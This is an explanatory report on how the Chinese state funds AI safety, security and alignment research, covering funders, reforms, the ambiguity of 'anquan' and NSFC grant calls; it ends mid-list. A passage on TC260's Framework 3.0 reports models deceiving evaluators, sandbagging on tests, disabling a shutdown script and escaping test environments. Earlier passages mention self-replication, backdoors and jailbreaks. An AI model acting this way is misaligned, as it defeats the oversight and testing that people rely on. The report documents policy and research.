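# Chinese state funding for AI safety, security and alignment research

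## How does the Chinese state pay for AI research?

The Chinese government funds AI research, including some work on keeping AI systems safe, secure or obedient to human intentions. The money comes through the bodies that fund Chinese science in general: a national science foundation, several ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, provincial and city governments, and the military. Communist Party commissions sit above these bodies and decide which fields matter most.

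Researchers' dependence on the state varies with the kind of research. China spent more than 3.92 trillion yuan (about $582 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026), but that includes what companies spend on their own products. The state pays for almost all basic research. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung et al., 2023) cites official figures that put the government's share at about 92 percent of the 150.4 billion yuan spent on basic research in 2020. A university group that wants to study how language models go wrong is therefore likely to apply to the state for funding.

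### Five kinds of research

AI safety, the broadest of the terms, means work on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. Its most discussed branch, frontier AI safety, concerns severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. One project might test whether a chatbot gives a novice real help toward a biological weapon. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing organization Concordia AI, Ng described a document from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. In it, the committee advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, but it had not yet attached concrete tests.

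AI alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it becomes very capable. A team might train a model on human ratings of its answers, then check whether the model has learned to answer well or only to write what raters like.

AI robustness means that a system keeps working despite unusual inputs or deliberate attacks. In the classic experiment, researchers put stickers on road signs and count how often a driving system misreads them. AI security means protecting a system, its data and its networks from attackers. For example, a researcher might try to extract patients' records from a medical model by asking it thousands of questions. Content security means keeping a model's output within Chinese legal and political limits. A typical project would build a filter that catches forbidden political statements even when the user has disguised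 the question.

These areas overlap. A prompt that gets bomb instructions from a chatbot may also get banned political commentary from it, and one grant can pay for the defense against both. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for safety and security, so a project's title seldom shows which one the money is for. The regulators' emphasis was clearer. Ng said that, as of 2024, binding rules on AI had concentrated on social stability and data security, though officials could extend developers' mandatory self-assessments to cover frontier risks.

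### Plans and priorities

Chinese research funding starts with government plans, the broadest of which is the five-year plan. The national legislature approved the current one, for 2026–2030, on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Outline of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*. Its short entry on frontier AI research lists chips, basic software, new model designs, algorithms for interpretability and decision-making, and data governance and security. It does not give a funding amount. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a standard tool of alignment research, so applicants in that field can cite the plan. In September 2026, officials of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) presented their own priorities, calling for more frontier research on AI and faster use of it in the sciences. Xinhua's account of the briefing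 does not mention AI safety.

The founding document for AI is the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, in which China's leadership set the goal of making the country a global leader in AI by 2030. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led the plan's implementation, set up advisory committees and directed money to both basic research and applications. Provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete for companies and talent. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, had only a minor role at that stage. It became the dominant AI regulator after 2020, by which time the main research channels were already in place.

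### Who hands out the money

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main state funder of basic research. Researchers propose projects, other scientists judge them, and the foundation gives the winners grants for a fixed period. Most of its money comes from the central budget, though the government encourages companies to contribute, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulations concerning use of natural science fund* (2024). Naughton and colleagues put its 2023 budget at 42.8 billion yuan, which covers every branch of science.

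MOST is responsible for larger, directed efforts. These include the National Key Research and Development Program, which is a family of thematic programs for applied work, and the New Generation AI megaproject, which funds large tasks that the state defines in advance.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is closer to companies and favors work that leads to a product. *China launches innovation task program targeting AI, robotics and key tech* (Ma, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the ministry and six other departments opened 24 tasks in six areas, including AI, to bidders. In this kind of contest, the state publishes a technical problem and invites institutes and companies to show that they can solve it.

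The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs research institutes and leads national programs, so it both spends research money and helps decide where it goes. In September 2026, it launched a national program with ten initial projects on questions such as dark matter and synthetic cells. Ma (2026) reported in *China steps up frontier science push with new program* that the program would try setting fewer targets in advance and tolerating more failure, which is quite different from how the ministries usually work.

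Provinces and cities pay for laboratories, research parks and subsidies out of their own budgets. The military has its own arrangements, and Naughton and colleagues expected these to stay largely outside the civilian reforms of 2023.

### What changed in 2023

Before 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) designed programs and ran many of them. It managed more than 40 billion yuan in 2020, the most of any of the 40 central departments that handle research funds, according to Caixin's opinion piece *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023). In the piece, Li Zhimin, a former head of the education ministry's science and technology center, complained that it was illogical for the ministry to make the plans, distribute the money and "act as referee, athlete, and judge at the same time."

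In March 2023 the leadership separated these jobs. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, created a Party body called the Central Science and Technology Commission. It decides on major national research projects, coordinates the national laboratories and links civilian with military research. MOST became the commission's executive office. Provincial Party committees were to set up their own counterparts to the commission.

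Naughton and colleagues see this as a transfer of authority from the State Council, China's cabinet, to the Party. The commission replaced several coordinating groups and, unlike them, can issue authoritative documents in its own name. About a year later, *The Technocracy*, from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, reported that the commission, under the senior Party leader Ding Xuexiang, had the power to allocate funds. It also reported that the commission had already pressed the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt guidelines that stress the commission's oversight of key research projects.

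MOST meanwhile lost the four agencies that took in applications, arranged reviews and monitored projects for it. Two went to NSFC. The larger, the High-Tech Research and Development Center, handled most of the key projects in the National Key Research and Development Program and had a science budget of about 13.3 billion yuan in 2022; the smaller had about 5.6 billion. Naughton and colleagues estimated that the transfer would increase the money under NSFC's oversight by about 40 percent. The other two agencies went to the health and agriculture authorities.

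It is less clear how much control the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has given up. A 2018 reform had the same aim, and Naughton and colleagues read the second attempt as a tacit admission that the first had failed. The current rules for the key programs are in *科技部 财政部关于印发《国家重点研发计划管理暂行办法》的通知* (2024), which MOST issued with the finance ministry. Under these rules, MOST still collects ideas for new programs, arranges the overall portfolio, inspects programs at key points and signs off on the finished result. It no longer chooses individual projects, but it still has a strong influence on which programs exist.

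### One yuan, from plan to laboratory

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) now leads some key programs. Its trial rules for them, *国家自然科学基金委员会主责国家重点研发计划重点专项管理实施细则（试行）*, give the best account of how their funding moves.

The foundation asks universities, institutes and companies what research they need, then proposes a program to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). MOST weighs the proposal against others and sends it up for approval. A group of experts then drafts an implementation plan with the problems to solve, the expected results and the estimated cost. MOST and the finance ministry examine the plan.

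Each year the foundation turns part of that plan into a project guide, the official call for applications. For every task, the guide lists the number of projects the state intends to support, a reference figure for state funding, any matching funds applicants must provide, and the selection method. The guide's drafters may not prescribe a technical approach, directly or indirectly. On paper, this is a useful protection for a field as unsettled as alignment, because officials can ask for more trustworthy models but must leave the method to applicants. The drafters may not apply or review applications in that round. Applicants normally have at least 50 days to apply.

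A university, research institute or company can apply for the funding, but an individual or a government body cannot. The project leader needs a doctorate or a senior title, should be no older than 60, and must work on the project for at least six months a year. Partner institutions sign an agreement beforehand on how they will divide the work and the funds. Reviewers assess the applications in writing, and applicants then defend their proposals in a second round. If there are no more applicants than places, the management agency should apply a stricter standard. The agency publishes the list of proposed winners before the foundation approves them.

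The agency releases money only after the winning institution signs a task contract that sets targets and a method for measuring them. It then pays the lead institution according to the contract and the progress of the work, and the partners receive their agreed shares. A research group may spend the money on graduate students' time or processor time. The group reports every November, has a mid-term check if the project lasts three years or more, and is evaluated pass-or-fail within six months of the project's end. If it fails the evaluation, the agency takes back any remaining central government money.

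Officials also award a lot of money without a competition, by commissioning a chosen institution directly. Secret projects come with a confidentiality agreement. But researchers must put the program's name and the project number on their published results, which lets outsiders trace the funding.

### Money that is not a grant

Core funding is money that an institution receives to run itself, and it pays for permanent staff, buildings and machines. A scientist on the payroll of a state institute can spend years on AI safety without ever winning a project grant, so grant totals leave that work out.

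Government guidance funds cause more confusion than any other funding instrument because the announced sums are so large. These funds use state capital, usually alongside other investors' money, to buy shares in companies. The state hopes for a return on its stake, whereas a research grant pays for knowledge and is not repaid. Singer and Sheehan date the first government venture funds to 2005, before the AI boom, and count an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 AI plan directed this existing system of funds toward AI, including in inland regions where private investors were scarce.

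*A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) concludes that guidance funds cannot credibly be compared with research budgets. Commentators had compared a $15 billion fund that Tianjin announced for its AI industry with US federal spending on AI research. According to the paper, the Tianjin sum did not appear to be an annual figure, to focus on research, to come from the central government or to be actual spending. A company that sells AI security tools could well receive investment from such a fund, but how much research followed would depend on the company.

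In procurement, the state is a customer, even if the supplier has to do research to deliver the product, as when a police department buys software to detect faked videos. The state also gives subsidies in kind, such as computing vouchers, through which a local government covers part of what a company or laboratory pays to rent processors in a data center. For research on large models, these vouchers can be worth as much as cash, but their stated value depends on the price an accountant assigns to an hour of computing.

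### Why no ministry publishes a figure

No ministry reports what it spends on AI safety. Budgets are organized by institution and program, and safety work appears as a task within a robotics program, a computer science grant or part of an institute's payroll. Estimating the total would require reading the projects one by one and deciding which count as safety work.

Colvin and colleagues estimated Chinese state spending on AI as a whole, using the categories US agencies use for their own research spending. Their estimate for the key programs in 2018 was $24 million, while CSET's was between $62 million and $267 million, mainly because CSET counted self-described AI projects. Safety is a narrower and vaguer label than AI, so it would leave even more room for disagreement.

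Much of the money is also hidden from public view. Only NSFC and the key programs published enough for Colvin and colleagues to analyze their full portfolios, and the two made up about 10 percent of what Chinese central and local governments spent on non-defense research that year. The state deliberately keeps some of the rest secret. Naughton and colleagues found that it generally classifies the details of its highest-priority research consortia, and they could find no official list of them. In these consortia, a lead institution, often a state-owned company, directs universities and businesses toward a target that the government has set.

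## What does anquan mean, and what then counts as safety funding?

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from enemies. *Anquan* (安全) covers both, so an official who writes *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全, "AI anquan") may mean preventing developers from losing control of a model, a database from being stolen, or a chatbot from criticizing the Party. A count of safety funding depends on which of these it includes.

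### The word and its compounds

A second word usually narrows the meaning. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is network security, the protection of computers and the connections between them, which English texts often call cybersecurity. *Shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security. *Neirong anquan* (内容安全) is content security, which concerns legal and political limits on content and has little to do with hacking. *Guojia anquan* (国家安全), national security, can include all of these.

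AI anquan is a newer compound, and Chinese institutions still explain how it differs from the older ones. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, compared it with network and data security in the preface to its 2026 report on governing AI anquan, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. CAICT wrote that the risks of AI arise in more varied and complex places, the defenses are still exploratory, testing is harder, and traditional management methods fit poorly.

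Officials also use the word in a stock phrase, *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the official English translation as "safe, reliable, and controllable," though "secure" would be an equally faithful translation of *anquan*. "Controllable" is also broad. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest risk list from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, covers both AI that escapes human control and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Engineers could therefore use the phrase in a grant application for either an emergency stop for a model or a domestic chip.

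### "Safety" or "security" in official English

The Third Plenum, the Party's main policy meeting of 2024, called in July for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI." Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the official English translation used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security." Readers abroad could take the change as a sign that the leadership had moved closer to the international debate about dangerous AI.

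The translation is weak evidence for that, because the Chinese term did not change. The context is more informative. According to Concordia AI, the meeting classed AI as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. Only some of those dangers involve an adversary, so the leadership was apparently using *anquan* to mean both security and safety.

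Other translations vary just as much. DigiChina (2019), a translation project at Stanford, published excerpts from a Chinese think tank's white paper under the English title *AI Security White Paper*. The passage on AI's "security implications" mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would associate with safety. TC260's own English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has "safety" in the title but commits China to "sustainable security" in the first principle. Two days after its release, China Daily (2024) described it as a framework on AI "security."

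The English translation of *anquan* has also shifted in industry pledges. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of commitments whose English version used the phrase "AI safety and security," according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). CAICT and several partners released an expanded version in July 2025. Its English title, as ITHome (2025) reproduced it, begins "China Artificial Intelligence Security," although both Chinese titles use *anquan*.

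### What TC260 has put on the list

A list of risks shows what officials mean by *anquan* better than a translated title does. TC260 has issued a framework listing risks every September since 2024, with the backing of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework is guidance and provides no funding, but it still matters. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while holding back from new binding laws. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against the framework. A researcher could similarly cite an entry to show a funder that the state takes a problem seriously.

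Version 1.0, from September 2024, lists 26 risks in two groups of 13. The first group covers flaws in the technology itself, such as unexplainable decisions, weak robustness, poisoned training data and interruptions to the chip supply. The second covers risks from how people use AI, including harmful content, cyberattacks, crime and "cognitive warfare," by which TC260 means propaganda and social media bots that shape public opinion.

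Loss of control was on this list from the start, as the last of the 26. TC260 placed it under ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, and treated it as a matter for the future. The risk it described was that AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. The original list also included the risk that AI might greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. TC260 asked for both better explainability, which is useful for alignment, and more work on detecting AI-generated content, partly to counter cognitive warfare.

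Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a third group called derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes these as the wider effects of mass adoption on society and the environment, including lost jobs, energy demand and threats to education. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, also notes a new scale of five risk levels, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

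*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies three substantive additions: social effects, open-source models and a fuller treatment of catastrophic risks. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, so a defect in one can spread to many products, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. TC260 now acknowledges that ordinary training data contains knowledge relevant to weapons that terrorists might extract. To address loss of control, it adds an appendix of principles, beginning with human control over final decisions, and suggests circuit breakers for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer find the countermeasures for open-source models unsatisfying because TC260 proposes little beyond stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

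Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC data center and a state cyberspace institute among the bodies that helped TC260 prepare it. Version 3.0 has separate entries for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. An agent might misuse its permissions, misread its goal, call a tool that an attacker has altered or rely on a corrupted memory. Robots might injure people, or a fault in one might spread through a fleet. Wen said that TC260 separated these risks because what an agent does online can now carry over into the physical world.

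A third new area is AI's effect on cybersecurity. Attackers need less skill than before, and defenses built on fixed rules may fail. TC260 also describes agents that launch attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

The section on flaws in models is the most important for alignment research. In it, TC260 writes that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface also warns about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. In 2024, TC260 had discussed loss of control as a distant ethical problem, but two years later it described related behavior as a fault that developers had already seen.

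### How analysts handle the word

Concordia AI uses "safety/security" for Chinese testing standards that cover both political content and dangerous capabilities, and "frontier AI safety" for technical research. Its database of Chinese frontier AI safety papers includes work on alignment, robustness and interpretability. This scope is wider than many readers would expect, and a paper on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, can count.

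Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders *anquan* as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, both in the title and in his description of the report. This preserves the ambiguity of the Chinese term but leaves readers to decide which sense applies. Sometimes the context makes it clear. CAICT's warning about "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效) is plainly about safety, and Ding himself uses "safety" alone when he refers to CAICT's "safety benchmark."

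In an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that began in 2019, experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and from Tsinghua decided to write parallel glossaries, in which each side would define the terms itself. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the purpose went beyond agreement: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

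In the second part of the Tsinghua glossary, the military law scholar Li Qiang found no established definition of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Under this definition, control is lost when a system does not pursue the objectives that humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee and intervene in it. The first half is close to the usual meaning of misalignment. But Tsinghua CISS also quotes TC260 using *shikong* for weapons knowledge that gets into the wrong hands. A Chinese project on "loss of control" could therefore study AI systems that humans fail to control or people who use AI to obtain weapons knowledge, and its title might not show which.

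### Three ways to count

The narrow rule counts only alignment and frontier AI safety. Research into why a model deceives its evaluators and tests of whether a model can help build a weapon would both qualify.

The middle rule adds robustness, interpretability and evaluation, whatever the application. It would include a project to keep tumor-detection software accurate when a hospital changes its scanners. Of the three rules, this is the closest to Concordia AI's practice. It excludes projects that check only whether output is legal or politically acceptable. A test for forbidden political answers is also an evaluation, so without this exclusion the count would include much of content security.

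The broad rule counts everything in the middle count plus anything labeled AI *anquan*, which adds content filters, data protection, secure computing and defense against AI-assisted hackers. It includes the middle count because the label alone would miss the many projects on interpretability or robustness that never use the word *anquan*.

The table applies these rules to eight titles. Only the last belongs to a real grant, a major project of the National Social Science Fund, the state's fund for social research. The other seven are names of risks from TC260's Framework 3.0. They are about as short as many project titles, and the table treats each as if it were the title of a funded project.

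| Title | English | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 行为偏离预期 | Behavior that departs from expectations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 安全机制不可靠 | Unreliable safety mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 可解释性不足 | Insufficient explainability | No | Yes | Yes |
| 鲁棒性不强 | Weak robustness | No | Yes | Yes |
| 训练数据内容不当 | Improper content in training data | No | No | Yes |
| 供应链安全风险 | Supply-chain security risks | No | No | Yes |
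| 网络防御能力滞后 | Lagging network defenses | No | No | Yes |
| 新时代中国国家安全法治体系和能力现代化研究 | Modernizing China's legal system and capacity for national security in the new era | No | No | No |

Two projects count as AI safety under the narrow rule, four under the middle rule and seven under the broad rule. If each grant were worth 1 million yuan, China's AI safety spending would be 2 million, 4 million or 7 million yuan respectively. These titles were chosen to cover a wide range, so the ratio between the totals may not hold for a real portfolio.

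A keyword search for *anquan* would do worse than any of the rules. Only three of the eight titles contain the word: those on safety mechanisms, supply chains and national security law. The search would miss the first title, although TC260's description of that risk includes models that deceive their evaluators.

Descriptions help but do not settle every case. TC260's entry on training data warns that false or biased material can disturb a model's "values alignment" and lead it to output illegal information. A project on that topic might teach a model to be honest, or it might remove political material that the censors dislike. The table leaves this entry out of the narrow and middle counts, but a more generous reading of "values alignment" would raise them to three and five.

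The real grant is the hardest to classify. Its title does not mention AI, so all three rules exclude it. Yet *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025), a paper on preventing an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl, lists the grant as its funding. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems that tolerate errors. The paper arguably belongs under the narrow rule. But a national security grant of this size probably supports many other studies, so counting all of its money as AI safety would be a larger mistake than leaving it out.

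### Does the ambiguity hide neglect?

China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's official language, thinks the shared word misleads foreigners. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge had also contributed to a CAC standard that puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of risks. On this view, the standard is a better guide than the pledge to what the companies meant by safety. Budgets could mislead in the same way, because a ministry could report generous spending on AI anquan when most of the money went to censorship and ordinary cybersecurity.

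According to the article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment holds the opposite view, that the vague term anquan has begun to cover international concerns, including existential risk. Lists from TC260, a committee under the CAC, support Sheehan. They have named loss of control since 2024 and now describe deceptive models in some detail, so officials are hardly using the word to hide the subject.

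Listing a risk is easy, though, and Chinese institutions have often given frontier safety low priority when they had to rank risks or choose what to test. CAICT rated loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark had covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity," but ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT has not dropped severe risks altogether, since it also tested coding models for misuse in cyberattacks and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the main focus of China's binding rules.

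Safety and security researchers use some of the same methods, which could be an argument for the broad count. Guardrails, for example, combine fixed rules with a trained classifier and can screen for both banned slogans and weapons instructions. The overlap is much smaller for the newer problems on TC260's list. An output filter is little help in finding out whether a model is failing a test on purpose. Researchers have to study the model's internal workings or work on the test's design, and funders of content-security research have no obvious reason to pay for either.

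Researchers may also choose whichever label attracts money, in which case titles would understate the safety work. Weng's paper is consistent with this, but one paper cannot establish a motive, and the national security project may just have had room for a student interested in AI. The same incentive could lead titles to overstate safety work, if a cybersecurity laboratory adds "alignment" to an old line of research once the word becomes fashionable. Therefore, neither a large total for AI anquan nor a shortage of grants with "alignment" in the title would be good evidence of how much frontier safety research China funds.

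## What AI safety work does the National Natural Science Foundation fund?

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds AI safety research in two ways. It announces topics and invites proposals on them, and it gives ordinary grants to researchers who propose their own topics. The announced topics are easier to track because NSFC publishes the planned number and size of the grants in advance. Ordinary grants are far more numerous, and the safety work they fund shows up only in individual award records and papers.

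NSFC's 2026 budget includes 41.86 billion yuan (about $6.15 billion) for the Natural Science Fund category, which pays for its grants, according to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster. That is 6.09 percent more than NSFC spent in 2025. The category makes up 81.71 percent of the budget, which implies a total of about 51 billion yuan. The remainder may include the key programs that NSFC took over in the 2023 reform. Since its founding in 1986, NSFC has spent 460.8 billion yuan on about 880,000 projects, an average of roughly 520,000 yuan each.

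It is unclear how much of this goes to AI. AI has its own application code, F06, and *2023 年度人工智能领域国家自然科学基金项目申请与资助情况综述* (Xie, Wang and colleagues) analyzes the applications and awards under it for 2023. But its statistics cover only some grant types, and applicants also submit AI projects under other codes. In its own AI calls, NSFC has directed applicants to F02 (computer science), T01 (interdisciplinary research) and G02 (management). A total for F06 would therefore be a minimum for AI, and it would not separate safety research from other AI work.

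### Grant types and review

The standard award is the general grant, typically worth about 500,000 yuan over four years. A young scientist grant is usually worth about 300,000 yuan over three years, and a key project grant two to three million yuan over five years. A general grant is enough to test existing language models, but training a large one would cost far more.

These are three of the 14 grant types that Wuhan Textile University listed in its 2024 notice to staff about NSFC's yearly application window. Others support research teams, scientific instruments and foreign scholars. NSFC also finances joint funds with partners such as companies, provinces and defense bodies. Young scientists receive a lump sum and don't have to submit a budget with their application, unlike applicants for most other grants.

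NSFC has more control over the subject of research in its larger programs. A major project applies several disciplines to one problem that NSFC has chosen. In 2025, NSFC's interdisciplinary department planned six, at no more than 15 million yuan each. A major research plan is a multi-year cluster of projects with a shared goal. NSFC's *关于征集 2026 年度交叉科学部重大类型项目拟立项领域建议的通告* (2025), in which the same department asked scientists to suggest new plans, set the budget at 200 million yuan for 2027–2034. NSFC also makes special grants outside the yearly round, for emergencies and for subjects it wants to start on quickly. It used these grants for its two recent calls on generative AI.

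Competition for NSFC grants is heavy. NSFC received 316,982 applications in 2023 and rejected only 1,485 at the preliminary check, according to *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Outside scientists score the rest, and a panel compares the strongest before NSFC decides. A proposal on deceptive language models therefore needs reviewers who consider deception by models a serious scientific question.

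NSFC is trying to fix two weaknesses of this system, according to Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026). It has promised lasting rules against *da zhaohu* (打招呼, "saying hello"), the practice of asking reviewers for favors. It is also continuing a pilot that uses unconventional methods to select and manage highly original proposals on which experts disagree. Alignment researchers could benefit from the pilot, since they disagree about which approaches have any chance of working.

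The rules also limit who can lead a project. Under NSFC's 2025 rules, an ordinary applicant needs research experience plus a doctorate, a senior title, or recommendations from two senior scientists. For its AI calls, NSFC has required a senior title and barred postdocs and graduate students from applying. Professors can include younger researchers on their teams, but those researchers cannot apply for this funding to pursue their own research agendas.

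### The plan for explainable AI

NSFC's major research plan on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods" is partly a safety program. In *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), the foundation criticized deep learning for being hard to explain, having a weak theoretical basis, needing too much data and computing power, and being vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. The plan was meant to end the dominance of "black box" algorithms.

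NSFC has organized every call since then around three problems: how deep learning works, how to combine learning with explicit rules so that the resulting systems are easier to explain and need less labeled data, and how to use the new methods in science. The agency also aims to support China's "dominant position" in international scientific competition, according to CSET's translation of NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025).

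"Explainable" has a broad meaning here. For example, an alignment researcher might want to find out whether a chatbot represents a statement as false while asserting it, and a chemist might want a neural network to yield a reaction pathway that other chemists can check. NSFC has written many more topics for work like the chemist's.

The table gives planned spending, in yuan, for four of the plan's annual calls. The 2023 figures come from NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023) and the 2026 figures from its *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026). All amounts are direct costs, meaning equipment, operating expenses and labor. The totals are the number of grants multiplied by their size.

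| Call | Exploratory grants | Key support grants | Integration grants | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 of 800,000 | 6–8 of 3 million | None | 34–44 million |
| 2023 | 25–30 of 800,000 | 6–8 of 3 million | None | 38–48 million |
| 2025 | About 15 of 400,000 | About 6 of 3 million | About 3 of 8–12 million | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | None | About 5 of 2 million | About 4 of 3–5 million | 22–30 million |

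The 2022 call was the most explicit about safety. One of its six exploratory topics was "safe and reliable next-generation AI" (安全可靠的下一代人工智能). NSFC asked for models that withstand adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also asked for methods that stay reliable when the data are noisy or unlike the training data. The topic also covered privacy, which had a separate key support topic as well. Applicants for the latter had to develop data-release methods that lowered a model's accuracy by no more than 1 percent.

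In 2023 NSFC dropped the heading but kept much of the substance. It moved adversarial examples and backdoors into an exploratory topic on privacy-preserving machine learning, which also covered encryption. Another exploratory topic included the theory of robustness and stability, and a third was about making neural networks less opaque by combining them with symbolic knowledge. The other seven exploratory topics ranged from graph networks to drug discovery. None of the eight key support topics was mainly about safety. They included solvers for differential equations, scientific databases and a platform for designing large biological molecules.

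By 2025 there was no topic on attacks or defenses. The closest work was in theory, where two of the five exploratory topics could help safety researchers. In one, NSFC asked for studies of odd events in training, such as "grokking," when a model that has memorized its examples suddenly learns the general rule much later. That topic also included detecting inputs unlike the training data. The other covered why abilities emerge in large models as they grow, how these models reason in steps, and how they learn from examples in a prompt. Developers need to predict when abilities will appear to know when to start testing for dangerous ones.

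This theory work fell under exploratory grants, the cheapest category. If NSFC spread its 15 exploratory grants evenly over the five topics, the two theory topics received about six grants worth 2.4 million yuan in total, or 4 to 5 percent of the round. A looser count could include a key support topic on automated theorem proving, which aims at more reliable reasoning. One integration project also covered why predicting the next word works so well as a training method, but its main purpose was to build a new kind of large model, with at least 7 billion parameters, that separates memory from reasoning.

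Seven of the 11 topics in the 2026 call are applications in science, medicine or engineering, such as designing stellarators (a type of fusion reactor), imaging at extreme scales, diagnosing disease from tissue slides and developing aerospace engines. Two of the other four have some bearing on safety. One is an integration project on training dynamics, in which NSFC wants researchers to explain why models come to prefer memorizing or reasoning and why training sometimes becomes unstable, and to run tests on models with at least 1 billion parameters.

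The other is about world models, which simulate an environment so that an AI agent can plan in it. The winning team must study uncertainty, planning under risk limits and safe decisions. Its simulations can break key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, at most 5 percent of the time, and agents using them must succeed in at least 85 percent of attempts at three or more kinds of tasks. This work is useful for keeping a robot from hitting someone, but it has little to do with whether a system is pursuing the right goal.

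Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, also found that a recent NSFC call favored AI for science, according to the University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026). She pointed to fusion energy and biomanufacturing. She described the individual sums as relatively modest but saw them as part of a systematic, long-term effort to spread AI through the sciences.

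The narrow count includes almost none of the funding from these calls, and the middle count includes a small share. Counting the entire 2025 round because of the word "explainable" would give a figure 20 to 25 times the 2.4 million yuan for the two theory topics.

The small share could reflect too strict a definition of safety work. A good theory of how large models learn might do more for alignment than another filter for harmful answers. Still, it would be odd to count all research on such a theory as safety work, because the theory would also help developers build stronger models, and NSFC presents it mainly for that purpose. In 2026 it asked researchers to turn their findings on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, into guidance for training large models.

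The shift in grant sizes is also a bad sign for new safety ideas. NSFC halved the exploratory grants between 2023 and 2025 and offered none in 2026. It may be winding the plan down and combining earlier results, as expected late in a long program, but a researcher with an untested method for detecting deception now has to seek funding elsewhere in the foundation.

### The generative AI program of December 2023

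In January 2024, Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* reported Concordia AI's judgment that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, whether through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilots. The article called funding a weak spot but said a grant program for generative AI safety and evaluation, announced in December 2023, might be the start of a change.

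The program that fits this description is NSFC's "Basic Research on Generative AI" (生成式人工智能基础研究), which took applications from 18 to 22 January 2024. In a notice from its research institute, Hong Kong Baptist University gave staff an internal deadline of 5 January for ethics paperwork, so NSFC plausibly announced the program in December 2023.

Safety was a smaller part of the program than Sixth Tone's description suggests. NSFC offered six topics:

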